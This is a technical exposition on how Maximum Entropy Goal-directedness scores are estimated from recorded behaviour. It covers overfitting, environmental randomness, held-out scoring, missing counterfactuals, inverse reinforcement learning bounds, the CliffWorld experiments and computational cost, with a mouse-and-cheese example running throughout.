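Suppose the observer adds the colour of the wall to her targets, so that the mouse may like cheese near some colours and dislike it near others. With ten colours she has ten parameters. If the mouse flips a coin on 100 trials, ten for each colour, the average estimate rises from 0.005 to 0.05. With a hundred colours and one trial for each, she can fit a separate preference to every move, and a mouse that moves at random always scores 0.69. (The formula gives 0.5 here, because one trial per parameter is far too few for the approximation.)

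A utility function that depends only on which of 40 squares the mouse is on has at most 40 independent values, even if it is represented by a neural network with thousands of weights. The danger is greatest when the targets are rich, such as camera images or passages of text, because then almost nothing limits how many distinctions the utility function can make.

A simple safeguard is to simulate agents that act at random and score them the same way. A mouse that flips a coin has an 11% chance of scoring 0.19 or more in ten trials. A real mouse's score of 0.19 from ten trials is therefore only weak evidence that it cares about cheese.

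### Mistaking luck for skill

Known-utility MEG depends only on expected utility. The observer can safely calculate it from the average utility in her recordings if nothing in the environment is random, but this method can fail badly if something is.

Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a move towards the cheese reaches it only 90% of the time. The best possible expected utility is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A mouse that always heads for the cheese has a 35% chance of reaching it in all of the first ten trials. If it does, its average recorded utility is 1, which is more than any policy can achieve in expectation. As the observer raises β to match this average, the formula's score grows without limit, although the true maximum is 0.69. The average log-probability of the moves doesn't have this problem, because it depends on where the mouse tried to go.

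*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) derives the exact difference between the two calculations. The difference is a sum of terms for luck, each comparing the value of the state the agent reached with the value the agent could have expected from its action. These terms average to zero in the long run but not in a finite record. In a deterministic environment, they are all zero. The distinction matters in practice because MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm adjusts β by comparing expected utilities, so an observer who gives it recorded utilities is using the shortcut.

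Fitting the moves makes the best utility function harder to find. In a two-step example with one recorded trajectory, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find two utility functions that each fit better than the one halfway between them. A search that accepts only improvements may therefore stop before reaching the best one. They leave open whether any method for random environments can be both practical to compute and as accurate as the data allow.

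### Scoring on new trials

The usual remedy for overfitting is to choose β on some of the trajectories and calculate the score on others. The observer has to set aside whole trajectories, because steps within one trajectory depend on each other. A Bayesian observer would instead give complicated goals a low prior probability.

The held-out score is instead too low on average, unless the first set of trajectories always leads to the best model. The average over the new trajectories is an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen β predicts the mouse, but MEG is the accuracy of the best possible β, which the chosen one can't beat.

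β must also stay finite. The mouse that eats on 80% of trials has an 11% chance of eating on all of the first ten. The best fit to those ten trials is β = ∞, which gives any move away from the cheese a probability of zero. As soon as the mouse makes such a move in the new trials, its score is minus infinity. One way to prevent this is to add two imaginary trials to the first ten, one in which the mouse approaches the cheese and one in which it doesn't. After ten approaches out of ten, the model then predicts an approach with probability 11/12 instead of 1.

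The average scores under this rule, again calculated from the definition, are:

| Mouse | True MEG | Scored on the ten trials used to fit β | Scored on new trials, with the two imaginary trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Approaches the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Always approaches the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

An observer who reports both scores gives readers a sense of how much overfitting there could be. The true value lies between the averages of the two scores, but it may lie outside the two scores from any particular set of recordings. She should not round negative held-out scores up to zero, because that would again make the mouse that flips a coin look slightly goal-directed.

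I think the held-out score is the better default when the goal is unknown. If the class of utility functions is large, any system can have a high in-sample score, whereas a high held-out score means that the fitted goal predicted behaviour that the observer had not used to choose it.

### The moves the mouse never made

As in the earlier three-door example, a mouse that always takes the left of two doors and finds cheese there scores 0.69 if there is nothing behind the right door and 0 if there is equally good cheese behind it. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the observer cannot learn which score is correct by making more of them.

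MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and state that MEG can't be computed from purely observational data. Under a soft-optimal policy, the probability of each action depends on how it compares with the alternatives, so the observer needs to know what the alternatives would have led to. It is enough for her to run different policies in the environment and measure the target variables, so she doesn't need a full causal diagram. Since she then chooses the actions herself, she doesn't have to worry about hidden common causes of the actions and their outcomes.

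The observer can fit one kind of utility function without knowing how the mouse's moves change the world, but it is useless. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) describes all the rewards that explain a given random policy. One of them is the log-probability that the policy gives to each action, multiplied by a constant. To find it, the observer only has to estimate how often the mouse takes each action. But this reward fits any policy that gives every action some probability, so it is another version of the made-to-measure utility function. She needs to know how moves change the world because she restricts herself to goals about the world, and not about the mouse's own moves.

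### Three ways to fill the gap

Sometimes the observer already knows the environment dynamics, as in a grid world, where the program specifies the result of every move. But the rules of an environment don't always specify its full dynamics. The rules of chess determine what each move does to the board but not how the opponent will reply, and the opponent is part of a chess program's environment. Similarly, the content recommender's developers know exactly what it showed each user, but no rule determines how those users would have responded to something else.

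She could instead use a simulator, where she can try any policy. The resulting score is correct for the simulated environment, but it applies to the real one only if both respond to actions in the same way. If she simulates an empty room behind the right door when the real room contains cheese, she will score the mouse at 0.69 instead of 0. More recordings of the mouse won't reveal the error, because it never opens that door.

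Finally, she can estimate the dynamics from the recordings by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. This works where the mouse has tried the alternatives. The mouse that eats on 80% of trials goes the wrong way on one trial in five, so she soon finds out what is on the other side. If a mouse goes wrong only once in a thousand trials, she will need about a thousand trials to see one mistake. If part of the maze can be reached only by making three such mistakes in a row, she will see the mouse get there about once in a billion trials.

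So the more reliably a system pursues its goal, the less its own trajectories reveal about the alternatives. This is a problem because the score is meant to detect exactly these systems. However, the environment's dynamics don't depend on who is acting, so the observer can learn what is behind the right door by sending in another mouse or opening it herself. Recordings of a clumsy explorer may therefore be more useful for modelling the environment than more recordings of the expert.

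### How many trajectories are enough?

The closest results come from IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider an observer who knows the dynamics of a task of fixed length and has *n* independent trajectories. They assume that:

- the utility function is a weighted sum of *d* features that the observer has chosen
- the weights are of limited size
- different weights lead to different behaviour.

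They prove two bounds that hold with high probability once *n* is large enough. The first shows that the recovered policy predicts new trajectories almost as well as the best soft-optimal policy in the class, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Earlier bounds on this shortfall shrank only in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving them took four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. The second bound shows that the squared error in the recovered utility function's weights also shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. They also show that no method can recover the weights at a substantially faster rate when the environment is deterministic and the agents are soft-optimal.

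The result is useful for measuring goal-directedness because it doesn't require the agent to be soft-optimal, since the guarantee compares the recovered policy with the best one in the class. It also doesn't require the agent to visit every state, because the guarantee is about fit on the kind of trajectories the agent produces.

The theorem limits how much accuracy an observer loses by choosing an imperfect model, which is the downward error in the held-out score, but it doesn't bound the score she would report. She has to estimate that accuracy from a limited number of trials, and the result depends on how many mistakes the mouse happens to make in them. For the mouse that eats on 80% of trials, the typical random error after 100 trials is about 0.055, eleven times the bias of 0.005. This error shrinks only with 1/√*n*, so she would need about 3,000 trials to reduce it to 0.01. Overfitting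 is therefore a minor problem compared with sampling error when the class of goals is small, but it can become the larger problem when there are hundreds of parameters.

Belomestny and colleagues analyse a single long recording instead of many separate ones. Successive steps in the recording depend on each other, so they assume that the agent's situation soon stops depending on where it started. The number of steps this takes is called the *mixing time*, and in their bounds a longer mixing time means a smaller effective sample. If the mixing time is 50 steps, a recording of 10,000 steps counts as roughly 200 independent observations. They also assume that every policy they consider gives every action at least some minimum probability, which excludes a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

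They too bound the fit and the recovered reward, but not a goal-directedness score. Since many rewards explain the same policy, they pick one by a least-squares rule and bound its error. Their main bound on the reward assumes that the observer can calculate exactly with the dynamics. When she has to estimate the dynamics as well, that approximation and the iterative calculation add further errors.

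The number of steps required rises steeply when the observer makes few assumptions about the form of the policy. In one of their results, the agent's soft Q-values are merely smooth functions of *k* continuous quantities. If *m* measures the smoothness, the squared error shrinks in proportion to

$$N^{-2m/(k + 2m)}$$

where *N* is the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. For *m* = 2 and two quantities, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many steps. For ten quantities it takes about 3,200 times as many. They prove a lower bound that shrinks at the same rate, so a cleverer method could not avoid this without further assumptions.

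More fundamentally, much of this literature assumes that the agent is goal-directed, which is what the observer wants to find out. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), for example, assumes that every agent follows the optimal policy for some reward plus a bonus for randomness, which makes the agent soft-optimal by definition. This is reasonable if the purpose is to learn what a goal-directed agent wants. But a theorem that holds only for soft-optimal agents can't guarantee a low goal-directedness score for a system without goals.

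Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that trajectories in one environment determine the reward only up to changes that leave the soft-optimal behaviour the same. This ambiguity is a problem for IRL when the inferred reward will be used in another environment. It doesn't affect MEG in the environment where the trajectories were recorded, because rewards that lead to the same predictions give the same score.

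### When part of the record is missing

The estimator requires a record of each decision and of what the agent could observe when it made it. Observers often have neither.

An observer who doesn't know what the mouse smelled may mistake a poor nose for a lack of interest in cheese. It might seem that she could estimate the quality of the nose along with β. But suppose the nose is right with probability *a* and the mouse follows it with probability *p*. Then it approaches the cheese with probability

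$$ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

This is 0.8 if the mouse always follows a nose that is right 80% of the time, if it follows a perfect nose 80% of the time, or if on 87.5% of trials it follows a nose that is right 90% of the time. Judged against what they smelled, these three mice score 0.69, 0.19 and 0.32. The observer can't tell them apart by their final moves, however many trials she records.

Behaviour over several steps can distinguish poor perception from weak preference. A mouse that wants cheese but has a poor nose has a reason to stop and sniff, while one with a perfect nose and little interest in cheese does not. Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) use differences of this kind in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*. In their setting, the researcher sees only the states that a person or robot passes through, not its observations, its beliefs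 or the commands it sends to muscles or motors.

Without access to the agent's beliefs, the current state is no longer enough to predict the next one, because where the mouse was a moment ago affects what it has smelled, what it now believes and so where it will go. Straub and colleagues therefore keep a probability distribution over what the agent might believe. At each step they use it to predict the next state, then revise it using the recorded state. They choose the agent's costs, sensory noise and other unknown parameters to maximize the product of the probabilities that these predictions gave to the recorded states.

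The method was applied to two simulated control tasks and to human navigation and reaching. In another task, where an agent can seek information about its location, the method could separate the uncertainty in the agent's perception from the costs the agent was trying to minimise.

The researcher has to specify the form of the dynamics, the sensory noise, the costs and the way the agent updates its beliefs, so the method estimates only some parameters. For non-linear systems, the fit is approximate because it treats the system as roughly linear around the recorded path. The method infers costs and does not produce a goal-directedness score. An observer could build one by comparing the fit with that of a randomly acting agent, but this score would not be MEG because it would measure how well a goal predicts states, not actions.

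Not recording the mouse's actions can lower its score even when the observer knows exactly what it perceived. On a dry floor, she can tell which way the mouse moved from where it ends up. If the floor is wet and the mouse slides to the opposite side on 10% of trials, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time will reach it on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of trials. If she assumes that it ended up where it meant to go, she will score it at 0.12 instead of 0.19. If she knows how often it slides, she can work back from 74% to 80%, but her estimate will be less certain because she can't tell on which trials it slid.

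### A score holds for particular circumstances

Even with complete recordings and known dynamics, MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore get arbitrarily different scores if an early decision takes them to different parts of the environment.

A maze has an east wing and a west wing, each with ten junctions and cheese on one side of every junction. Two mice always go to the cheese in the east wing and choose either side with equal probability in the west wing. They differ only at the entrance, where one turns east and the other west. Both wings offer the same amount of cheese, so the turn at the entrance is no evidence of a preference for cheese. The first mouse scores 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 for cheese and the second scores 0. Longer wings could make the difference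 arbitrarily large.

Both scores correctly describe what the mice did, but neither describes what they would do in the other wing. The observer can't find this out by running simulations unless she has a copy of the mouse to simulate, because a model of the maze shows what would follow from any move but not which move the mouse would make.

Combining recordings from different circumstances doesn't solve the problem either. If the observer puts one of these mice in each wing equally often, it eats at 75% of junctions overall. With a single β for cheese covering both wings, the score is 1.3, well below 3.5, the average of separate scores for the two wings. She can recover the 3.5 by adding the wing to her targets, but the extra parameter increases overfitting.

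A narrow range of circumstances can also make the wrong goal look right. If a lamp always hangs above the cheese, "it goes to the cheese" and "it goes to the lamp" predict the mouse's moves equally well. If the lamp were hung on the other side, the two predictions would differ. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals, which should still predict behaviour when circumstances change, from spurious ones. They leave extending MEG to these interventions for future work.

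## How is the score computed, and what does the computation cost?

When the mouse has a single decision to make, the observer can find the best β with a pocket calculator. When it makes several moves in a row, the value of each move depends on what the mouse will do afterwards, so she has to work out a plan for the mouse before she can predict any of its moves. MacDermott and colleagues give one algorithm for a known utility function and another for an unknown one. Both repeat this planning many times, which takes most of the computing time.

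### Planning backwards

Soft value iteration starts with the last move and works back to the first. Suppose the mouse stands on the middle of three squares and has two moves, each left or right. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. Ending on the right-hand square, which holds the cheese, is worth 2, and ending anywhere else is worth 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let β be log 2, so that each extra unit of value doubles the odds of an action.

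Consider the last move. From the right-hand square, moving right is worth 2 and moving left is worth 0. Their weights are 2² = 4 and 2⁰ = 1, so the model predicts that the mouse moves right with probability 4/5. The soft value of the square is log₂(4 + 1) = 2.32. From the left-hand square, the mouse can no longer reach the cheese in time. Both moves have a weight of 1, so each has a probability of ½, and the soft value is log₂ 2 = 1. (It is not 0 because the smoothed maximum gives some credit for having two equally good options.)

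On its first move, the mouse can go right to the square with soft value 2.32, which gives a weight of 5, or left to the square with soft value 1, which gives a weight of 2. The model therefore predicts that the mouse moves right with probability 5/7.

The observer could also get the total weight of 7 by listing the four possible routes and adding up 2 to the power of each one's utility, which gives 4 for right-right and 1 for each of the others. But with twenty moves there are about a million routes, while the backward calculation still handles only three squares and two actions at each step. If the floor is slippery, the observer uses the average value of the squares where the mouse might land instead of the value of a single next square. Adding up routes no longer gives the right answer in that case, because the mouse doesn't choose how it slides.

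A forward calculation gives the predicted mouse's expected utility. The mouse starts on the middle square, and after one move it is on the right with probability 5/7. It ends on the right with probability 5/7 × 4/5 = 4/7, so its expected utility is 8/7, or about 1.14.

### When the goal is known

The algorithm for a known utility function takes the MDP and the mouse's policy as inputs and has six steps:

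1. Choose a starting value of β and a learning rate α.
2. Run soft value iteration with the current β.
3. Turn the resulting values into action probabilities with the softmax formula.
4. Subtract the expected utility of this model policy from that of the mouse: $g = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U]$.
5. Replace β by β + αg.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until β settles, then calculate how much better the model predicts the mouse's moves than random guessing does.

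The observer raises β if the mouse does better than the model, because she has assumed too little competence, and lowers it if the mouse does worse. The mouse that always moves right in the three-square world has an expected utility of 2, compared with 1.14 for the model, so β = log 2 is too low for it.

The difference in step 4 is exactly the slope of predictive accuracy as β changes. In an MDP, the accuracy is β times the mouse's expected utility minus β times the soft value of the starting state. The second term equals the highest total that any policy can achieve for β times its expected utility plus its causal entropy. For any one policy, this total is a straight line in β whose slope is the policy's expected utility. The maximum of these lines is a convex curve, and its slope at each β is the expected utility of the best policy there, which is the soft-optimal one. The slope of the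 accuracy is therefore the mouse's expected utility minus the soft-optimal policy's. The accuracy is also concave in β, because it is a straight line minus a convex curve, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

For the original mouse, which makes one decision and eats on 80% of trials, the accuracy is 0.6β − log(e^β + e^(−β)) and its slope is 0.6 − tanh β. With a learning rate of 1, β starts at 0, moves to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68 in the first three steps, and converges to log 2, or about 0.69.

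MEG doesn't depend on the units of utility, but the learning rate used to search for β still has to suit them. If cheese is worth +100 and no cheese −100, the best β is 0.0069. With the same learning rate of 1, the first step takes β from 0 to 60. The model mouse then always eats, so the next step takes β to 20. After that, β goes to −20, 140, 100 and back to 60, and the cycle repeats forever. If the utilities are multiplied by 100, the learning rate must be 10,000 times smaller for the search to follow its original path.

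An observer can avoid choosing a learning rate by using bisection. Because the curve is concave, the sign of its slope at the current β shows whether the best value is higher or lower. She can start with an interval that contains the best value and repeatedly halve the interval, with one round of planning per halving. Twenty rounds narrow the interval by a factor of about a million.

### When the best β is infinite

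For a mouse that always eats the cheese, the best β is infinite. The algorithm never reaches it, but the score still approaches the true value. With a utility of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, and a learning rate of 0.1, the score is about 0.0025 too low after 1,000 steps and 0.00025 too low after 10,000.

The observer can also calculate the limit directly, by planning backwards with only the best actions, but she has to handle ties carefully. MacDermott and colleagues describe the limiting policy as choosing uniformly among the best actions, which is correct for a single decision but not always for a sequence of decisions.

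Suppose a mouse chooses between two doors, then between two more behind the one it picked. Both doors on the left lead to cheese, but only one on the right does, and all the cheese is equally good. The most random policy that always eats takes each of the three routes to cheese with probability 1/3, so it goes left at the first choice with probability 2/3. A mouse that always takes the same one of these routes scores 2 log 2 − log 3 = 0.29, whichever route it is. If the observer instead assumed that the mouse chose uniformly at each step among the doors that can still lead to cheese, she would give a score of 0 to a mouse that takes a left route and 0.69 to one that takes the right route, even though they do equally well.

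### When the goal is unknown

When the observer does not know the goal, she has to search for the utility function as well as β. She gives the utility function adjustable parameters θ, which might be the weights of a neural network, and at each round she changes both. The gradient for the parameters is

$$\beta \left( \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta,\beta}}[\nabla_\theta U] \right)$$

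where $\nabla_\theta U$ is the direction in which changing the parameters increases utility fastest. The rest of the algorithm is the same as before: plan backwards, form the model policy, compare it with the mouse and adjust.

If the utility function is a table with one number for each square, the observer applies the formula by comparing how often the mouse visits each square with how often the model predicts it will. She raises the value of squares the mouse visits more often than predicted and lowers the value of squares it visits less often. With a neural network, she makes the same comparison, but changing one weight may affect the values of many squares at once.

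MacDermott and colleagues leave out the factor β. This only changes the length of the step while β is positive, but the step would go in the wrong direction if β became negative. A network that can scale its outputs freely doesn't need a separate β, so the observer can fix it at 1. The network's weights then set the scale instead, and they grow without limit when the best β would be infinite.

A table keeps the problem concave if the observer works with the mouse's policy itself rather than a few recordings, but a network usually makes it non-concave. Suppose the network calculates the value of cheese by multiplying two weights. The value is 1 when both weights are 1 or both are −1, but it is 0 halfway between these settings, where both weights are 0. Two equally good solutions can therefore have a worse one between them. If the search starts with both weights at 0, the gradient is also 0,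 so the algorithm stays there and gives a score of 0 for any mouse.

MacDermott and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound because MEG is a maximum over the whole class, so no policy the search finds can score higher than MEG, wherever the search stops. An observer who restarts the search several times should therefore report the highest score. The average is also a valid lower bound, but a needlessly weak one.

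### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. It gets +10 for each step it spends on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. It has four actions, and with probability 0.3 the wind moves it one square further up than its chosen action would. The safe route therefore stays below the cliff and leaves room for the wind to push the agent up.

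The unknown-utility score was computed using a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, which assigns a utility to each state. The network starts from random weights, so the reported score is the mean over several runs of the search, with a measure of the spread.

The number of moves in a run is in their code but not in the paper. The scores imply that it is at least 28, since the highest known-utility score is 37.8 and 27 moves with four options each allow at most 27 × log 4 = 37.4. They adapted an algorithm from the open-source library imitation, but this doesn't determine the number, because imitation's runs have 40 moves on a narrower grid in *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and 8 in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)*.

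In one experiment they enlarged the goal so that it covered 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares along the top row and the back column. For each version they scored an optimal policy:

| Length of goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score roughly halves as the goal gets bigger, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. The unknown-utility score stays high. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the optimal agent heads for the nearest part of the goal region, even when the region is large. A utility function that rewards only those nearby squares predicts the agent's route better than the true reward does, so the search finds a narrower goal than the real one.

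The known-utility score rises slightly between lengths 3 and 4, although the task gets easier. This is consistent with the theory, because an optimal policy's score depends on how many equally good moves the agent has along the way, and enlarging the goal can change the best routes so that they include fewer such moves.

In the first row of the table, the average run reached only 34.3, below the known-utility score of 37.8. The environment's own reward is a utility function over squares, so if the network can represent it closely, the maximum over all the network's utility functions can't be much below 37.8. In that case, the searches ended on average at least about 3.5 short of the maximum, perhaps because they stopped at a local maximum or before converging. Runs for the other goal lengths may also have fallen short, but the known-utility scores there are too low to show it.

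With only 40 squares, the observer can use a table of 40 numbers instead of a network. The table can represent every utility function over the squares, including the environment's reward, and it makes the search concave when the policy is known. A network becomes useful when there are too many states for a table, but then there is usually no way to check how far the search's result is below the maximum.

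In the other experiment the agents were *ε-greedy*, which means that they take the best action except on a fraction ε of their moves, when they choose at random:

| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
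| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores correctly fall towards 0 as the agents become more random. The unknown-utility score should also be somewhat higher. An ε-greedy agent makes disastrous mistakes as often as harmless ones, whereas a soft-optimal agent mostly avoids the disastrous ones. The soft-optimal model therefore can't reproduce the ε-greedy agent's mistakes if the observer has to use the true reward, which penalises the cliff heavily. A network can fit them better by giving the cliff a smaller penalty.

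But this hardly explains an elevenfold gap at ε = 0.1. At that setting, the agent takes the best action on at least 90% of its moves, but its known-utility score is only 2.4, compared with 37.8 for an optimal agent. If 2.4 were correct, some policy would earn the same average reward with only 2.4 units less entropy over the whole run than random choice. A reduction of that size is about enough to guarantee an outcome that random choice produces 9% of the time. An agent that moves at random has a much smaller chance than that of crossing nine columns, avoiding the cliff and then holding the goal square for most of the run.

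The known-utility figures in this experiment therefore look too low. The search for β may not have converged, which always makes the score too low. Rewards in CliffWorld add up to hundreds over a run, so the search is sensitive to the learning rate. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. The downward trend is believable, but it would be unwise to read the gap between the columns as a measure of how much better some other goal explains the agent.

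### What the fitting looks like in practice

The code in the imitation library shows a typical search. In each round, a neural network assigns a reward to every state. A backward pass then computes the soft-optimal policy, and a forward pass computes the expected number of visits to each state. The program compares these with the demonstrator's visits and adjusts the network's weights. By default, it stops when no state's expected visits differ from the demonstrator's by more than 0.001, when the gradient is nearly zero, or after 1,000 rounds.

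The library's 40-move example uses a grid of 4 rows and 7 columns and a network with the same 256 hidden units. The demonstrator is soft-optimal for the true reward, and the program receives the demonstrator's exact expected visits. After 750 rounds, the largest error was 0.047 visits, small but well above the stopping threshold. Simulated runs with the learned reward earned 324.8 on average, compared with 325.1 for the demonstrator.

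A poor choice of utility class gives a much worse result. When the program could use only linear functions of the square's coordinates, the largest error was still 12.9 visits after 750 rounds, and the average reward was 116. An observer who used this class would underestimate the demonstrator's goal-directedness because no function in the class describes the demonstrator's goal well.

The learned reward looked quite different from the true one, even when the behaviour matched. Squares just below the goal received almost the same reward as the goal, since the wind tends to carry the agent up from there. This does not affect a goal-directedness score, but it means the fitted utility function is not a reliable estimate of the agent's true one.

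When the program used ten recorded trajectories instead of exact visit counts, it did not converge. The largest error stayed at about 0.51 visits between rounds 250 and 750, while the overall size of the network's weights grew from 20 to 51 and the gradient got larger. A likely cause is luck with the wind, which can push the fitted rewards to extremes, just as lucky moves on a slippery floor can push up β. The simulated runs still earned an average of 325.7, so an observer would not have noticed the problem from performance alone.

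### Counting the operations

For each state and action, the backward pass multiplies the value of every possible next state by its probability. In CliffWorld this takes 40 × 4 × 40 = 6,400 multiplications per time step. The forward pass takes the same number. If a run has 40 moves and the search takes 1,000 rounds, one fit needs 6,400 × 40 × 2 × 1,000 = 512 million multiplications. Five restarts need about 2.6 billion. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds or minutes. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop.

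Most of these multiplications are by zero, because an action in CliffWorld can lead to at most two squares, depending on the wind. If the program stores only the transitions that can happen, each time step needs 40 × 4 × 2 = 320 multiplications, one-twentieth of the original number.

The trouble starts when many features describe the world, because each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states. The following counts assume four actions, 40 moves and 1,000 rounds:

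| World | States | Multiplications per time step, all next states | Multiplications per time step, two next states | One complete fit, two next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWorld | 40 | 6,400 | 320 | 26 million |
| 20 yes-or-no features | 1 million | 4.4 × 10¹² | 8.4 million | 6.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 50 yes-or-no features | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10²⁰ |

At a trillion multiplications per second, the fit with 20 features would take about four days if the program included every possible next state and less than a second if it included only two. With 50 features, it would take about 23 years even with only two next states. Memory would run out first, because storing one eight-byte number for every state takes 9,000 terabytes. Fifty yes-or-no features are not many for a household robot, let alone a content recommender with millions of users.

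Finding β by repeated halving takes about 20 rounds of planning instead of 1,000, which reduces the computation for known-utility MEG by a factor of 50. Adding six more features would increase the computation by more than that factor.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the run. If a system runs indefinitely, the observer can multiply utility by a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. She then repeats the backward calculation until the values stop changing. Each repetition shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of γ, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes up to 66 repetitions when γ is 0.9 and up to 688 when γ is 0.99.

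MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for a fixed number of steps without discounting. An observer who discounts utility must also discount the log-probabilities of later moves, or the terms in the accuracy formula no longer cancel. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the weights of all the moves add up to at most 10, so with four options per move the score cannot exceed 10 × log 4 ≈ 13.9, however long the system runs.

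### When the agent cannot see everything

These counts assume that the agent knows what state it is in. A mouse with a poor sense of smell doesn't, so its best move may depend on everything it has smelled and done so far. With four actions and two possible smells, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by eight. After ten steps there are about a billion, even if the maze has only a few squares.

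Sometimes a summary of the history is enough. If the mouse stands still and takes ten independent sniffs, it needs to remember only how many pointed left. There are 11 possible counts, compared with 1,024 possible sequences. But no such shortcut is available in general. Planning in a fully observed MDP takes time polynomial in the number of states, whereas finding an optimal policy for a limited number of steps under partial observation is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time method for such problems and doubt that one exists.

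MacDermott and colleagues also define MEG for partially observed problems, but their algorithms apply only to ordinary MDPs, as does the theorem that each expected utility has exactly one maximum entropy policy.

### Avoiding repeated planning

IRL researchers have faced the same bottleneck for years. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most IRL algorithms as alternating between two coupled steps. In the MEG algorithms, one step plans with the current utility function and the other revises that function based on the result. Several techniques reduce the computation that planning requires, but an observer who wants a goal-directedness score can't simply adopt them all.

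If a system's dynamics are linear and its costs quadratic, a formula gives the soft-optimal policy exactly, as a normal distribution. Straub and colleagues note that computing the soft Q-function exactly is not feasible for general dynamics and rewards, so they use a linear approximation around the recorded trajectory. This takes one backward pass and one forward pass for each set of parameters, whereas the usual method starts from a random trajectory and plans repeatedly until it converges. The approximation is good only near the recorded trajectory, which is a weakness if the score depends on distant alternatives that the agent avoided.

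Sampling is more general. The observer simulates some routes and uses them to estimate the total weight of all possible routes, the *partition function*. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) describes Guided Cost Learning, a well-known sampling method, as combining maximum entropy learning of neural costs with sample-based policy optimisation. The policy improves along with the costs, so more of the simulated routes come from the regions that contribute most to the total weight.

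*Single-loop* methods save computation by improving the previous plan by one step after each small change to the utility function, instead of planning again from scratch. A small change in utility should need only a small change in the plan. Because the plan is always slightly out of date, a convergence guarantee has to cover both the plan and the utility function. For a neural network, a method can converge to a point where the gradient is zero without reaching the maximum, as the network with two zero weights shows.

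Inverse soft Q-learning avoids the inner planning problem altogether by fitting the action values Q directly. Any table of these values determines a policy through the softmax formula. It also determines the utility that would make this policy soft-optimal, namely

$$u_t(s,d) = Q_t(s,d) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid s,d\big]$$

The observer can therefore adjust Q until the policy predicts the mouse well and then read off the utility. This is a flawed way to measure goal-directedness, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability can be produced by some table of Q-values. An unrestricted search will therefore fit a twitching creature as well as a hungry mouse. The resulting utility depends on the action as well as the state, so it is again a made-to-measure utility function. To allow only goals about squares, the observer must require the right-hand side to be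 the same for every action in a given state. She needs the environment dynamics to check this, but she no longer has to plan again for each utility function.

Adversarial training has a similar problem. One network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from an imitator's, and the imitator learns to produce behaviour that the network mistakes for the demonstrator's. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* describes the best-known version, GAIL, as matching how often the demonstrator and the imitator visit each state-action pair. A perfect imitator of the mouse that always turns left would also always turn left. It would predict the mouse's behaviour very well without showing whether the mouse wants cheese.

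### Why approximate planning can make the score too high

The lower-bound guarantee requires the model policy to be exactly soft-optimal for some utility function in the class. If the planning is only approximate, the policy may lie outside the set that MEG allows, and it could then score higher than the best policy in that set.

The mouse in the earlier example always finds the cheese when it is on the left, and finds it 60% of the time when it is on the right. Its MEG for cheese is 0.19, because a preference for cheese doesn't explain the bias to the left. A policy that exactly copies the bias predicts the mouse better and would give a score of 0.36. If a flawed approximation favours the left, the observer can get any score up to 0.36 and believe her estimate is cautious. For the mouse that always turns left, the true score for cheese is 0, but the approximate score could be as high as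 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the soft Q-function or the expected utilities makes the result an approximate lower bound. If β times the estimated Q is within δ of the correct value for every action, the log-probability of a move can be wrong by up to 2δ: up to δ from the action's own weight and up to δ from the total by which the softmax formula divides it. Over *n* moves, the score can therefore be too high by up to 2*n*δ, which is 4 units for 40 moves and a δ of 0.05.

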